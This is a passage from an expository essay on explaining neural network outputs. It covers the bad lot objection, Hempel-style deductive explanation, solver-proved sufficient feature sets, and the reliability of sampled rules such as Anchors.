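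If someone is 90% sure of picking the true explanation when it is on the list, but only 50% sure that it is on the list, the probability of H is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, which is too low to justify believing H. Anyone who believes the best explanation must therefore already think that the truth is probably among the candidates. This is a probabilistic version of the closure assumption, and comparing the candidates with one another provides no evidence for it.

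*Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* (Dellsén, 2017) divides replies to the objection into revisionary ones, which accept that inference to the best explanation needs a new formulation, and reactionary ones, which reject the objection. Jonah Schupbach's reply is reactionary. He thinks that if the objection counted against inference to the best explanation, it would count against every form of inference, and that this form is being faulted for failing at something it was never meant to do. He is right that even a valid deduction can't guarantee its own premises. But a user who acts on an explanation relies on its conclusion, and so still needs some reason to think that the list of candidate causes contains the true one.

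Dellsén reports Peter Lipton's argument that people can always avoid the objection by comparing a hypothesis with its own negation, since one of the two must be true. However, the negation of "the crossbar decided the label" is "something other than the crossbar decided the label", which covers every other stroke, every combination of strokes and the background. It is hard to judge how well such a mixture explains anything.

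Stathis Psillos objected that van Fraassen's arguments, if they worked, would equally undermine van Fraassen's own empiricism. Van Fraassen and three co-authors responded in *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, 1997). Iranzo (2001), in *Bad Lots, Good Explanations*, finds the replies by Psillos and Lipton unconvincing but also rejects van Fraassen's critique, arguing that its conclusion doesn't follow. He holds that the justification for believing an explanation doesn't come from comparing it with rivals at all. For neural networks, this suggests testing an explanation directly, for example by removing the crossbar and checking whether the label changes, instead of comparing it with other explanations.

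Davey's revisionary reply in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations* (2024) is the most useful for conversions. Davey allows an inference to the best explanation only when the reasoner already has certain justified beliefs about the set of all easily available explanations. People can therefore make the inference only fairly late in an inquiry, when they already know a good deal. Most users of an explanation display are at a much earlier stage. In the PHAR example, a user who saw only the rule that won the tie-break would have no beliefs about its easily available rival. A designer could meet part of Davey's demand by showing both rules, or at least by saying that a second rule had the same score.

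### Rules of the field and rules of the network

A deduction also needs a rule that leads from the cause to the output. This rule can describe the subject matter, such as medicine or lending, or it can describe how the network's outputs depend on its inputs. Either kind can make the argument valid, but only a rule about the network explains why it gave its output.

Hakizimana and Ledezma Espino proposed a framework in 2025 that uses rules of the field. They call it Nomological Deductive Reasoning ("nomological" means "concerning laws") and model it on the philosopher Carl Hempel's idea that explaining an event means deducing it from laws. Hakizimana, in *Extended Nomological Deductive Reasoning (eNDR) for Transparent AI Outputs*, summarises the original framework and extends it. A prediction h follows from conditions C and laws L:

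C₁ ∧ … ∧ Cₙ ∧ L₁ ∧ … ∧ Lₘ ⊢ h,

where ⊢ means that the prediction can be deduced from what precedes it. One of his laws is that a patient over 60 with high blood pressure has a high risk of cardiovascular disease. A 65-year-old with high blood pressure meets both conditions, so the high-risk prediction follows. A doctor can check every step of this argument against medical knowledge.

The argument would still be valid if the network had labelled the patient high-risk because of the hospital's name on the scan, but it would then justify the label without explaining why the network produced it. If the network had labelled the same patient low-risk, the deduction would contradict the output, so the doctor would learn that the network had probably made a mistake, but not why.

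Whether the law explains the output depends on how the system is built. If the system calculates its prediction from the laws, they describe the last step. But Hakizimana allows any black-box model to extract the features that the laws use. If that model wrongly detects high blood pressure, the deduction starts from a false condition, and the laws can't explain the error.

The extended framework also turns laws into continuous formulas, which may not match their wording. One of Hakizimana's illustrations is

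L₁(x) = (blood pressure × age) / (1 + age).

For a blood pressure of 150, the formula gives about 146.7 at age 45 and 147.7 at age 65. Age has almost no effect in the formula, so it can matter only if a separate condition restricts the law to patients over 60. If a system used the formula without that condition and displayed the law in words, users would see a valid deduction from a rule that the system did not follow.

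Hakizimana reports that early tests in finance produced explanations aligned with human reasoning, and he plans to use rule coverage to measure how closely the system follows its knowledge base. Neither alignment with human reasoning nor rule coverage would reveal a mismatch with a separate network. Detecting one requires measuring fidelity, which is how often the rule gives the same output as the network.

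A high-fidelity rule can still differ from the network in an important way. Suppose experts in some field hold that the right answer is yes exactly when x₁ is on together with x₂ or x₃. This rule agrees with the three-input network on seven of the eight inputs, including (1, 1, 0), where both give yes. But the rule requires x₁ to be on, while the network's output depends only on how many inputs are on. The two differ on (0, 1, 1), where the network gives yes and the rule gives no, so a test set without that input would show perfect agreement.

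*Logic Based Explanations for Neural Networks*, by João Leite, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, describes an approach that falls between the two kinds of rule. The researchers worked with networks that classify drawings of trains as type A, B or C. By experts' definitions, a long freight train, for instance, is type B. The researchers trained small additional networks to read concepts such as "long train" and "freight train" from the main network's internal activity. If both concepts are present, the label "type B" follows from the definitions.

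For the three networks they tested, all the justifications were correct in 85.5%, 94.2% and 90.6% of cases. The concepts in these arguments come from inside the network, so they are tied more closely to it than Hakizimana's medical laws would be. One concept, "war train", could be read with about 99% accuracy from four of the network's 10,480 internal features. But a network can carry information that it doesn't use, and the definitions that link the concepts to the label still come from the experts. A justification can therefore be true of the train without describing how the network classified it.

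Leite and colleagues then removed the experts' definitions and had a program learn new ones from the concepts and the network's outputs. In one experiment, the learned definitions matched the network's output in 98.7% to 99.7% of cases, depending on the train type. For type B, the program learned "a long freight train, or a passenger train that is not empty", whereas the experts' definition doesn't require the passenger train to be non-empty. The two definitions are equivalent for real trains in this collection, because a passenger train always has something in its wagons. They can differ when the small networks misread a drawing and classify a train as both empty and a passenger train. The experts' definition then still yields "type B" but the learned one doesn't, and only the main network's output can show which definition describes that network better.

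## Can the deduction be proved from the network itself?

Running a network on an input is already a deduction of its output. The network's formula is the rule, the input's values are the case and the output is the result. For the input (1, 1, 1), the three-input network computes max(0, 1 + 1 + 1 − 1) = 2. This exceeds 0.5, so the output is yes. The argument is valid, but it is a poor explanation because it uses every input value, which means 784 pixels for a small image of a digit, and covers no other input. A conversion therefore has to produce a shorter argument that covers more inputs.

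Leaving features out of the premises shortens the deduction and makes its rule cover more inputs. If the network outputs yes whenever x₁ and x₂ are both 1, those two values are enough to deduce the yes, whatever the other features are. A sufficient feature set provides a rule of this kind. The hard part is proving that the rule also holds for all the inputs that nobody has run through the network.

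### Deleting features one at a time

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva described a way to do this in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*. They first write the network as a list of constraints. For the three-input network, the list is

y − s = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1, with y ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0;

if z = 1, then y ≤ 0; if z = 0, then s ≤ 0; z is either 0 or 1.

Here y is the network's score. The switch z records whether the max(0, …) step cut off a negative number, and s is the size of that number. For any input, the only value of y that satisfies all the constraints is the score the network computes.

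To test whether certain features guarantee a yes, they add as constraints the input domain, the values of those features and the opposite output, here y ≤ 0.5. They then run a solver, which searches for values that satisfy every constraint. Any solution is a counterexample, an input in the domain that has those feature values but gets a no. If there is no solution, the features guarantee the yes.

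Suppose each input ranges from 0 to 1 and the test fixes x₂ and x₃ at 1 but leaves x₁ free. Then y − s = x₁ + 1, which is at least 1. If z = 1, then y is 0 and s must be negative, which violates the constraints. If z = 0, then s is 0 and y is at least 1, which contradicts y ≤ 0.5. No counterexample exists, so x₂ and x₃ are sufficient.

The full method starts with all the features and tries to delete each one in turn. If the solver finds no counterexample, the feature stays out. Otherwise, it goes back in. One pass is enough because later tests fix fewer features, which can't make a needed feature unnecessary. For (1, 1, 1), the method first deletes x₁, as above. It then tries to delete x₂, but with only x₃ fixed, the solver finds the counterexample (0, 0, 1). Deleting x₃ fails in the same way, so the result is {x₂, x₃}.

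Deleting x₂ first gives {x₁, x₃} instead, and deleting x₃ first gives {x₁, x₂}, so the pair the user sees depends only on the order of deletion.

The deletion order affects which pixels of an image are kept. When Ignatiev and colleagues deleted pixels from the top left corner to the bottom right, the method kept the bottom part of the image. They call this result logically correct but admit that it may not satisfy users, because it gives no reasonable hint of why the image got its label. Deleting the pixels far from the centre first, or the dark pixels first, produced different sets for the same images. None of the sets for a handwritten 1 followed the shape of the digit. The network had to tell 1s from 3s, and a 3 can cover much of the same area as a 1, so some pixels outside the 1 were needed to rule out a 3.

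A designer can use this freedom to convert an existing explanation rather than replace it. If a saliency map ranks x₁ and x₂ highest, deleting the lowest-ranked feature first removes x₃ and leaves the pair the map highlighted. The designer can also test the highlighted features directly. If they are sufficient, deletion can shorten the list further. If they aren't, the solver returns an input with the same values for those features but a different label, which shows that the guarantee requires at least one feature the map didn't highlight.

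Explanations found by sampling often fail this test. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) checked feature sets from Anchors and SIS, which both rely on sampling. On handwritten digits, traffic signs and small photographs, neither method produced a sufficient set for more than 25% of the images. For the photographs, the figures were 3% for Anchors and 0% for SIS, even though the test allowed the remaining pixels to change only very slightly. Anchors is designed to find rules that usually hold, so it may still have met that goal, but a designer can't present its rules as guarantees.

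### The first tests

The networks that Ignatiev and colleagues explained in 2018 were tiny by current standards. Each had one hidden layer of 10, 15 or 20 neurons between its input and output. Most of the datasets were tables, such as medical records and congressional votes, with 9 to 32 features. The better of two kinds of solver usually found a minimal set in a fraction of a second on a laptop.

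The sets were often large, averaging 60.5% of the features overall and from 28.5% to 86.7% in the different collections. One feature out of 14 was enough for some credit applications, while some records in other collections needed every feature. Finding a minimum set, the smallest possible, took much longer and reduced the mean only to 52.6% for the collections where it succeeded. For three collections, the program couldn't explain all the records within its 30-minute limit.

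Images were harder still. For networks that distinguished two digits, finding a minimal set took about 53 seconds on average, and the set contained 64% of the pixels, or about 500 of 784. The program found no minimum set for any digit within an hour. A rule with 500 conditions is shorter than the full calculation, but few people could use it to understand why the network chose a label.

In one small experiment, researchers trained four networks separately on the same voting data and explained how each one classified the same list of 16 votes. Each explanation was a set of three to five votes, and all four sets were different. The proofs therefore apply to particular networks, and a user can't read them as facts about what makes a politician a Republican.

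### The input domain is part of the rule

The same input to the same network can have very different sufficient sets, depending on which other inputs the rule has to cover. Here are the minimal sets for (1, 1, 1) in the three-input network.

| Range allowed for each input | Minimal sufficient sets | Why no smaller set works |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 1.4 (within 0.4 of the input) | the empty set | no smaller set exists |
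| 0 to 1 | {x₁, x₂}, {x₁, x₃}, {x₂, x₃} | with only x₃ fixed, (0, 0, 1) gives a no |
| −1 to 1 | {x₁, x₂, x₃} | with x₁ and x₂ fixed, (1, 1, −1) gives a no |

All three rows follow from how far the sum x₁ + x₂ + x₃ can fall. The output is yes when the sum exceeds 1.5. At (1, 1, 1) the sum is 3, so it can fall by anything less than 1.5 without changing the output. If inputs range from 0 to 1, freeing one feature can lower the sum by at most 1, which leaves the output at yes, but freeing two can lower it by 2, which changes the output. If inputs range from −1 to 1, freeing one feature can lower the sum by 2. If each feature stays within 0.4 of its original value, freeing all three lowers the sum by at most 1.2, so the output stays yes.

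The empty set is a correct answer, but it is useless as an explanation because it doesn't identify a cause. It means that the output is yes everywhere in the region, so we can deduce it without knowing any feature's value. This proves that small changes can't alter the answer.

The statement "x₁ and x₂ guarantee a yes" is therefore incomplete, because it is true for inputs from 0 to 1 but false for inputs from −1 to 1. If a designer shows users the feature set without the domain, users may assume a domain for which the rule is false.

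It makes sense to keep the domain finite because, as Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues point out in *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, a network learns from a finite set of examples, so its training covers only a finite range of inputs. It behaves unpredictably on inputs far outside that range. But even a finite domain can contain many inputs that no one would ever submit. If each pixel can vary freely between black and white, most of the resulting images look like static. A rule that has to hold for static as well as for digits will probably need many pixels, which may be one reason the sets from 2018 were so long.

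Restricting the domain to a small region around the input has the opposite drawback, because the resulting rule covers only near copies of the original image. In the tests by Bassan and colleagues, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, pixels outside the set could change by at most 0.01 for digits and traffic signs and 0.001 for photographs. People could hardly see such changes. The rule doesn't show that the label would stay the same if someone erased a pixel outside the set.

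The domain is a premise, so some of the doubt about the original explanation can become doubt about the domain. For a given input, this premise is easy to check by comparing each value with its stated range, unlike the closure assumption needed to reason back from an output to its cause. Deciding whether the ranges include the cases a user cares about still takes judgement.

### What a proof costs

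Each test takes a lot of computation because of the max(0, …) steps, called rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU is either on, passing its number along unchanged, or off, giving 0. Once we know which ReLUs are on, the rest of the network is linear arithmetic. But 20 ReLUs have about a million combinations of on and off, and 60 have more than a billion billion. Solvers can rule out many combinations at once, but no known method does so quickly in every case. Bassan and colleagues note that such tests are NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network, but finding one, or proving that none exists, can take time that grows exponentially with the network's size. Deletion also needs one test per feature, or 784 tests for a digit.

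Bound propagation avoids some of this work by calculating the range of values that each neuron could take. In the three-input network, if x₂ and x₃ are 1 and x₁ is anywhere from 0 to 1, the score must lie between 1 and 2. That is above 0.5, so no solver is needed. But the ranges can be too wide, because the calculation treats neurons as if they varied independently. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one neuron computes x₁ + x₂, another computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) and an output adds the two. With x₁ between 0 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.5, the first neuron can reach 1.2 and the second 0.5, so the calculated maximum is 1.7. The true maximum is 1.4, because the neurons reach their highest values at different values of x₂.

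When the ranges aren't enough to answer the question, Gomes and colleagues run the solver but use the ranges to simplify the problem. If a ReLU is on throughout its range, or off throughout, they remove its switch z. The final feature sets are identical to those of the 2018 method. For a network with six layers of 12 neurons that classifies digits from 64 features, the average time per explanation fell from about 19 seconds to 2. On smaller networks, the extra calculations often took more time than they saved. With four layers of eight neurons and 784 pixels, the total time for 20 images rose from 1,456 to 2,444 seconds.

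*Slice and Explain* splits a feature's range in half and tests each half separately. A rule holds for the whole range exactly when it holds for both halves, and more ReLUs stay on or off throughout a half than throughout the whole. But splitting three features creates eight smaller problems, and the gains depended heavily on the data. In networks with four hidden layers, splitting cut the time by 40% for one medical dataset and raised it by 35% for another. It didn't help in networks with two hidden layers.

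Another approach runs the tests on a smaller network. Bassan and colleagues merge neurons that behave alike and replace their outputs with ranges that include every value the originals could produce. The smaller network then gives a range for each label's score. If the lowest possible score for the original label is at least as high as the highest possible score for every other label, the features are sufficient in the full network too. If the ranges overlap, the program tries a counterexample on the full network. If the label changes there, the feature being tested must stay. Otherwise the program restores some of the merged neurons and tests again. It starts with 10% of the neurons and adds 10% at each step, so it can settle many features without restoring all the neurons.

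*FAME* reduces the number of tests by freeing many features at once. Testing features separately can't justify this, because at (1, 1, 1), with inputs from 0 to 1, each feature is dispensable on its own, but freeing any two together can change the output. *FAME* therefore uses the kind of budget described above. For every rival label, it calculates how far that label is from winning and the most that each freed feature could contribute to closing the gap. It frees features as long as their combined contributions stay within every budget, then recalculates the budgets and looks for more features to free. The resulting set is always sufficient, but it may not be minimal, because the calculations rely on bounds that can overstate a contribution and so keep a feature that could have been freed.

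| Method | Network and input | Input domain | Time with the older method | Time with the new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Slice and Explain* | 4 hidden layers of 16 neurons, 13 features | full ranges | 3,318 s in total | 1,974 s in total |
| Gomes and colleagues | 6 layers of 8 neurons, 784 pixels | full ranges | 459 s per image | 126 s per image |
| Bassan and colleagues | 7 hidden layers of 200 neurons, 784 pixels | within 0.01 | 208 s per image | 122 s per image |
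| Bassan and colleagues | convolutional network for traffic signs, 1,024 pixels | within 0.01 | 6.5 hours per image | 2.8 hours per image |
| *FAME* | smaller convolutional network for traffic signs | within 0.01 | 185 s per image | 7 s per image, not proved minimal |

The times come from different computers and networks, so they can be compared only within a row, between the last two columns. In the last row, the faster method's sets were also slightly shorter on average (322 features versus 338), even though only the older method proves that its sets are minimal. The two methods delete features in different orders, and a minimal set can be longer than a different set that contains a few superfluous features.

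*FAME* also produced explanations for a residual network, in which some connections skip layers. The network had five convolutional and two linear layers and classified photographs of 1,024 pixels. Exact methods ran out of time or memory, but *FAME* finished on every image it processed, and its main stage took about 32 minutes per image. That stage freed an average of 476 pixels, though the reported average for the complete procedure was lower, at 241. By either average, more than half of the image stayed in the explanation. The guarantee covered only changes of up to 2/255 in each colour value.

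Proofs are now possible for networks with over a thousand neurons, but mostly because researchers narrow the domain. Current language models are far larger, and Bassan and colleagues acknowledge that verification tools remain limited for state-of-the-art models.

### From fixed values to ranges

A sufficient feature set is also narrow because it fixes each feature at one exact value, so a rule about a patient who is 1.825 metres tall doesn't apply to one who is 1.82. In *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues widen each value into a set of values that still guarantees the output.

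One of their examples is a program that grades students. The final score is the larger of R and 0.3Q + 0.6X + 0.1H, where R is the mark for an optional project and Q, X and H are the marks for a quiz, an exam and homework. All marks run from 0 to 10, and a score of at least 7 but below 9 earns a B. A student with Q = 5, X = 10, H = 5 and R = 8 has a score of 8. The quiz and project marks alone guarantee the B, because the project mark keeps the score at 8 or above, and even perfect exam and homework marks would raise the weighted sum only to 8.5.

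The method then widens the range of quiz marks as far as it can, then the range of project marks. Under the widened rule, any student with a quiz mark from 0 to 6.6 and a project mark from 7 to 8.8 gets a B. This rule covers many more students than the original and makes the role of each mark clearer. The quiz mark matters only because a higher one could lead to an A, so it has an upper limit but no lower one. For features without a numerical order, such as the colour of a car, the method adds one value at a time and keeps each value if the guarantee still holds.

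The order in which features are widened also affects the result. In the three-input network with inputs from 0 to 1, {x₁, x₂} is a sufficient set for (1, 1, 1). Since x₃ may be 0, x₁ + x₂ must exceed 1.5 to guarantee the output. Widening x₁ first lets it take any value above 0.5, but then x₂ must stay at exactly 1. Widening x₂ first reverses their roles. Letting both take any value above 0.75 is also valid. All three rules are true, but they give a user different impressions of how much each feature matters.

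Izza and colleagues developed the method for other kinds of classifier, including collections of decision trees. In principle it also works for neural networks, because each widening only needs another test of whether the output can change. Kolárik and colleagues describe a more general kind of rule for networks, called a space explanation, which can relate features to one another. The condition x₁ + x₂ > 1.5 is such a rule, and it covers every case in the three sets of ranges above, plus others. It is still readable because it adds only two features, but a condition that combined hundreds of pixels would not be. Deleting a feature makes a rule both more general and shorter, whereas using a more complicated form of rule can make it more general but longer.

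### Hempel's conditions and two counterexamples

A proved rule and the input's values form an argument of the kind that philosophers have studied under the name of deductive-nomological explanation. Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim set out its conditions in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948):

1. The premises logically entail the statement to be explained.
2. The premises include at least one general law, and the deduction needs it.
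3. The premises have empirical content, so that people can test them.
4. The premises are true.

An explanation based on a sufficient feature set meets these four conditions. Its law is the proved rule, for example that every input with values from 0 to 1 and x₁ = x₂ = 1 gives a yes. The rule describes only one network, so it isn't a law of nature, but it supports claims about inputs that nobody has tried. However, the complete calculation of the output meets the conditions equally well, even though it uses all the input's values. Critics of this model of explanation found more serious cases, in which an argument meets the conditions but explains nothing.

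One concerns asymmetry. Someone can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height and the angle of the sun, and this explains the shadow's length. They can just as easily deduce the pole's height from the length of the shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall.

The same reversal is possible with a network. If each input is 0 or 1, the output yes and x₃ being 0 together imply that x₁ is 1. This deduction needs both premises, so it is minimal, yet the output doesn't explain the input. The definition of a sufficient feature set excludes the reversed argument by allowing only input features as premises and only the output as the conclusion.

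A causal model gives a better reason for this restriction. *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (Kar, Lorini and Masquelier, 2026) studies networks whose neurons either fire or don't at each time step. Each neuron after the input layer has an equation that states when it fires in terms of its own earlier activity and the neurons that feed into it. The equations therefore show the direction in which the network computes, unlike a plain list of constraints.

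The other counterexample concerns irrelevance. The philosopher Wesley Salmon imagined a man who regularly takes birth control pills and doesn't become pregnant. No man who takes the pills becomes pregnant, so the deduction is valid and its premises are true, but the pills are irrelevant. Deleting unnecessary premises removes the one about the pills, because being a man is enough by itself. In the three-input network, {x₁, x₂, x₃} is sufficient for (1, 1, 0), and deletion removes x₃ for the same reason. A minimal set therefore can't contain a completely irrelevant feature. Kar and colleagues present this guarantee as the main advantage of their method over SHAP, which lacks it.

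Minimality guarantees that each feature in the set makes a difference to the output for at least one input in the domain. Suppose a minimal set contains x₁. Without x₁ the set would not be sufficient, so some input in the domain has the original values for all the other features in the set but gets a different output. Changing only x₁ in that input to its original value restores the original output, because the input then matches the whole set.

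That input need not be the one the user asked about, so minimality removes features that never matter but can keep one that made no difference in the user's case. For (1, 1, 1), the set {x₁, x₂} is minimal because x₁ makes a difference when x₂ is 1 and x₃ is 0, but turning x₁ off at (1, 1, 1) doesn't change the output. Salmon's example has the same problem if the pills work perfectly for everyone who takes them. Then "he takes the pills" is also enough to deduce that the man won't become pregnant, and someone who deletes "he is a man" first ends up with the pills as a minimal explanation.

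### Features and logic that nobody wrote

AlRegib and Prabhushankar argue in *Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks* (2022) that deduction plays little part in explaining neural networks, because a network learns both its features and its logic from data. In a conventional program, a person chooses the features and writes the rules, so the premises of a deduction are available before the program runs, but no one has stated such premises for a network.

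According to the work on sufficient feature sets, the numbers in a network's formula are fixed once training ends, so anyone with access to them can write the formula down as constraints. These constraints can serve as premises for a deduction because they are true of the network, whether a person or a training procedure produced the numbers. The deletion method therefore works the same way on the three-input network, with its hand-chosen weights, as on a network trained on thousands of digits.

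Their point about features is stronger. The constraints describe pixels and neurons, while a user asking about a 7 thinks of strokes and crossbars. A proof that 500 pixels guarantee the label contains no premise about a crossbar. To deduce the label from a crossbar, someone would have to define which combinations of pixels count as one, and the solver can't check whether that definition matches what people mean by the word. Researchers who build proofs on circuits, the parts of a network proposed as the mechanism behind a behaviour, have to interpret those parts in a similar way.

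The constraints also have to describe the network as it actually runs. They usually represent its numbers as exact, but a computer rounds them at every step. When two labels have nearly equal scores, rounding can reverse their order, so a proof about the exact formula may not hold for the running program. Requiring the winning label to lead by more than the largest possible rounding error would prevent this, but the explanation would then have to hold more features fixed.

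## What must be assumed to turn it into a generalisation from cases?

An abductive explanation concerns a single output. To turn it into a generalisation, someone collects other inputs that share the suspected cause, runs the network on them and infers a rule from the outputs. The rule was a premise in the abductive explanation and is now the conclusion. It goes beyond the evidence because it also covers inputs that nobody collected.

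*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) describes a network that judges whether a sentence is positive or negative. For "This movie is not bad", LIME credits the word "not" with making the label positive. The word does not always have this effect, because the network labels sentences containing "not good" negative. A better rule uses "not" and "bad" together, because sentences that contain both almost always get a positive label.

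A false rule can fit six of the three-input network's eight possible inputs. Suppose someone sees that the network gives a yes for (1, 1, 0) and suspects that x₁ was the cause. They try (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1) and get a yes both times. They then try three inputs with x₁ off, (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0), and get a no each time. All six cases fit the rule "yes exactly when x₁ is on", but the rule fails on the two remaining inputs, since (1, 0, 0) gives a no and (0, 1, 1) gives a yes. The correct rule, "yes exactly when at least two inputs are on", also fits the six cases.

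For the generalisation to be sound, the cases must come from the population the rule is about and resemble the original input in ways that affect the network's output. The rule must use features that support generalisation, and the cases used to test it must be different from those used to choose it.

### Which cases, and how many

The safest way to collect cases is to draw them at random from the population. One of the four inputs with x₁ on gives a no, so ten random draws from these four would include that exception about 94% of the time. Someone who searches only among inputs that gave a yes will never find it. For the same reason, a display of similar images that the network also labelled 7 can't include an exception, however common exceptions are.

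Random cases also support a numerical claim. If a rule fails for a fraction p of the population, the chance that n independent cases contain no exception is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n cases without an exception, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rule fails for at most about 3/n of the population. If the true failure rate were higher, fewer than 5% of such samples would be free of exceptions.

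A hundred cases without an exception still allow a failure rate of up to 3%, and 300 allow up to 1%. These figures come from the approximation 3/n, which is poor for very small samples. For three cases, the exact formula gives 63%, so three similar examples can't establish that a rule usually holds, even if drawn at random. The cases must also be independent. Three hundred frames from one video are nearly identical, so they provide much less evidence than 300 separate photographs.

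The bound no longer applies if how often each input occurs changes, even if the network stays the same. Suppose that only 1% of the inputs with x₁ on are (1, 0, 0). Someone could easily test 100 of these inputs without meeting the exception and correctly conclude that "x₁ on gives a yes" fails at most 3% of the time. If (1, 0, 0) later makes up half of the inputs with x₁ on, the rule will fail half the time. The sample gave no information about this because it measured how often the exception occurred, not whether the network had one.

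Choosing a rule after looking at the cases also weakens the bound. Suppose 20 candidate rules each fail 3% of the time. Any one of them has about a 5% chance of passing 100 cases without a failure, but if their failures are independent, the chance that at least one does is about 62%. Someone who reports only a rule that passed and applies the bound to it will be overconfident. They can test the chosen rule on new cases, or allow for all 20 candidates by using about 6/n instead of 3/n.

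### Similarity and the choice of features

People often collect cases by looking for inputs similar to the original, which requires a measure of similarity. For (1, 1, 0), an obvious measure is the number of values that differ. The nearest inputs are then (0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1), and the first two give a no. But the network's score depends only on how many inputs are on, so if similarity is measured by that score, the nearest inputs are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), which both give a yes. The input (0, 1, 1) also shows that a yes doesn't require x₁.

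The nearest-neighbour displays of digits came closer to this ideal than the displays of trading days, because the search for similar digits used the network's weights. Even with a suitable similarity measure, a person still has to decide which of the neighbours' shared features belongs in the rule.

In 1955, the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed why cases alone can't settle which generalisation to draw. He defined "grue" to apply to things examined before a certain time if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined before that time is both green and grue, so the same evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". But the first rule predicts that emeralds first examined later will be green, and the second predicts that they will be blue.

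A network's outputs can fit similar pairs of rules. Suppose that, in a sample, every image with a crossbar came from one scanner and got the label 7. The sample fits the rule that images with a crossbar get a 7, but it also fits the rule that they get a 7 if they came from that scanner and a 1 otherwise. A network might depend on marks left by the scanner, so the second rule could be correct even though it looks contrived.

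Goodman's answer was to prefer terms that people have often used in past generalisations, such as "green". This is less helpful for a network, whose features come from training and may not match any human term. Ribeiro and colleagues kept a few parts of a photograph of a beagle and pasted other pictures over the rest. An image network still predicted "beagle" with more than 90% confidence for scenes that were underwater or in the sky, and for one with a human body. A person would be unlikely to generalise from the original photograph to these images. The best remedy is to test the network on cases where the candidate rules disagree, such as (0, 1, 1) in the three-input network or a crossbar from a different scanner.

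### Rules that usually hold

Many useful rules have exceptions, as those found by Anchors do. The method needs a way to generate altered versions of the input. For text, it replaces words outside the rule with others of the same part of speech, favouring words with similar meanings. For tables, it keeps the values named in the rule and takes the rest from other records. The search then has four steps:

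1. Start with an empty rule, which applies to every altered input.
2. Create longer rules by adding one condition at a time.
3. Run the network on altered inputs that meet each rule's conditions, and take more samples where the best rules are still hard to separate.
4. Keep the ten most precise rules and extend them again, then return the rule with the widest coverage among those that meet the precision target.

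The published experiments used a precision target of 95%, meaning that at least 95% of the inputs meeting a rule's conditions had to get the original output. A rule can therefore fail for up to 5% of the inputs it covers and still meet the target. The confidence level for the sampling was also 95%, so the method can occasionally accept a rule that fails more often than that. *MAnchors* (2025), which speeds up the method by reusing rules, keeps both thresholds.

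Ribeiro and colleagues tested the rules on new records. For a neural network with two layers of 50 units, average precision was 95.6% for predicting income, 96.7% for loans and 93.4%, slightly below the target, for whether released prisoners would be arrested again. Coverage was 7.6%, 16.6% and 1.1% respectively, so each rule applied to few other records. Applying LIME's formulas to all new records gave a precision of only 66% to 80%. With an Anchors rule, it is at least clear which records the rule doesn't apply to.

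Rules become long when an input is close to the boundary between two outputs. In one example, a boosted-tree model gave a man a 57% probability of earning over $50,000. The resulting rule used nine of his twelve recorded features, including his age range, education and marital status. The rule was accurate, because almost any change would have altered the prediction, but few other people met all nine conditions.

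A sufficient feature set can also allow exceptions. In a probabilistic version, a set X qualifies for an input x if

P(N(x′) = N(x), given that x′ᵢ = xᵢ for each i in X) ≥ t,

where N is the network, x′ is a random input and t is the required probability. An exact sufficient set always has a probability of 1, and *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018) describes the rules found by Anchors as a probabilistic extension of such sets. If all eight inputs of the three-input network are equally likely, x₁ alone qualifies for (1, 1, 1) at t = 0.75. At t = 0.95, two features are necessary. At t = 0.5, the empty set is enough, because half of all inputs give a yes.

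Allowing exceptions shortens explanations but makes them harder to find. Fixing another feature never invalidates an exact set, but it can lower the probability for an inexact one. With x₁ on, 75% of inputs give a yes, but also fixing x₃ off lowers this to 50%. Deleting features in a single pass can therefore miss a shorter explanation. For (1, 1, 0) and t = 0.75, trying to delete x₁, then x₂, then x₃ removes only x₃ and leaves {x₁, x₂}, although either x₁ or x₂ alone would be enough.

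For a decision tree, people can calculate these probabilities exactly, since each path through the tree covers a known share of the inputs. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) reports sets averaging five to nine features for most of the inputs it covers. On the same trees, Anchors often included features that appeared to matter in the samples but were not on the path the tree had followed, so they played no part in calculating the output.

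### Checking sampled rules against the model

Ribeiro and colleagues informally describe a rule found by Anchors as one for which changes to the other features "do not matter", but their formal definition allows exceptions. Researchers in formal explainability have tested the rules against both standards.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, applied the strict standard to explanations of boosted trees, which add up scores from many small decision trees. For each explanation, a solver searched all possible inputs for a counterexample. One model classified a pit viper as a reptile, and Anchors explained this by its lack of hair, milk, teeth and fins. A toad in the same dataset also lacks all four, but the model classified it as an amphibian. The model didn't use hair or teeth at all, and their absence merely went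 together with the reptile label in the samples.

Ignatiev and colleagues then repaired the explanation by deleting features from the full description, starting with those that Anchors hadn't chosen. This produced a guarantee with six conditions: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail. It kept two of the original four conditions. Guarantees were generally longer than the rules from Anchors; for German credit records, they averaged 9.0 features, compared with 2.2.

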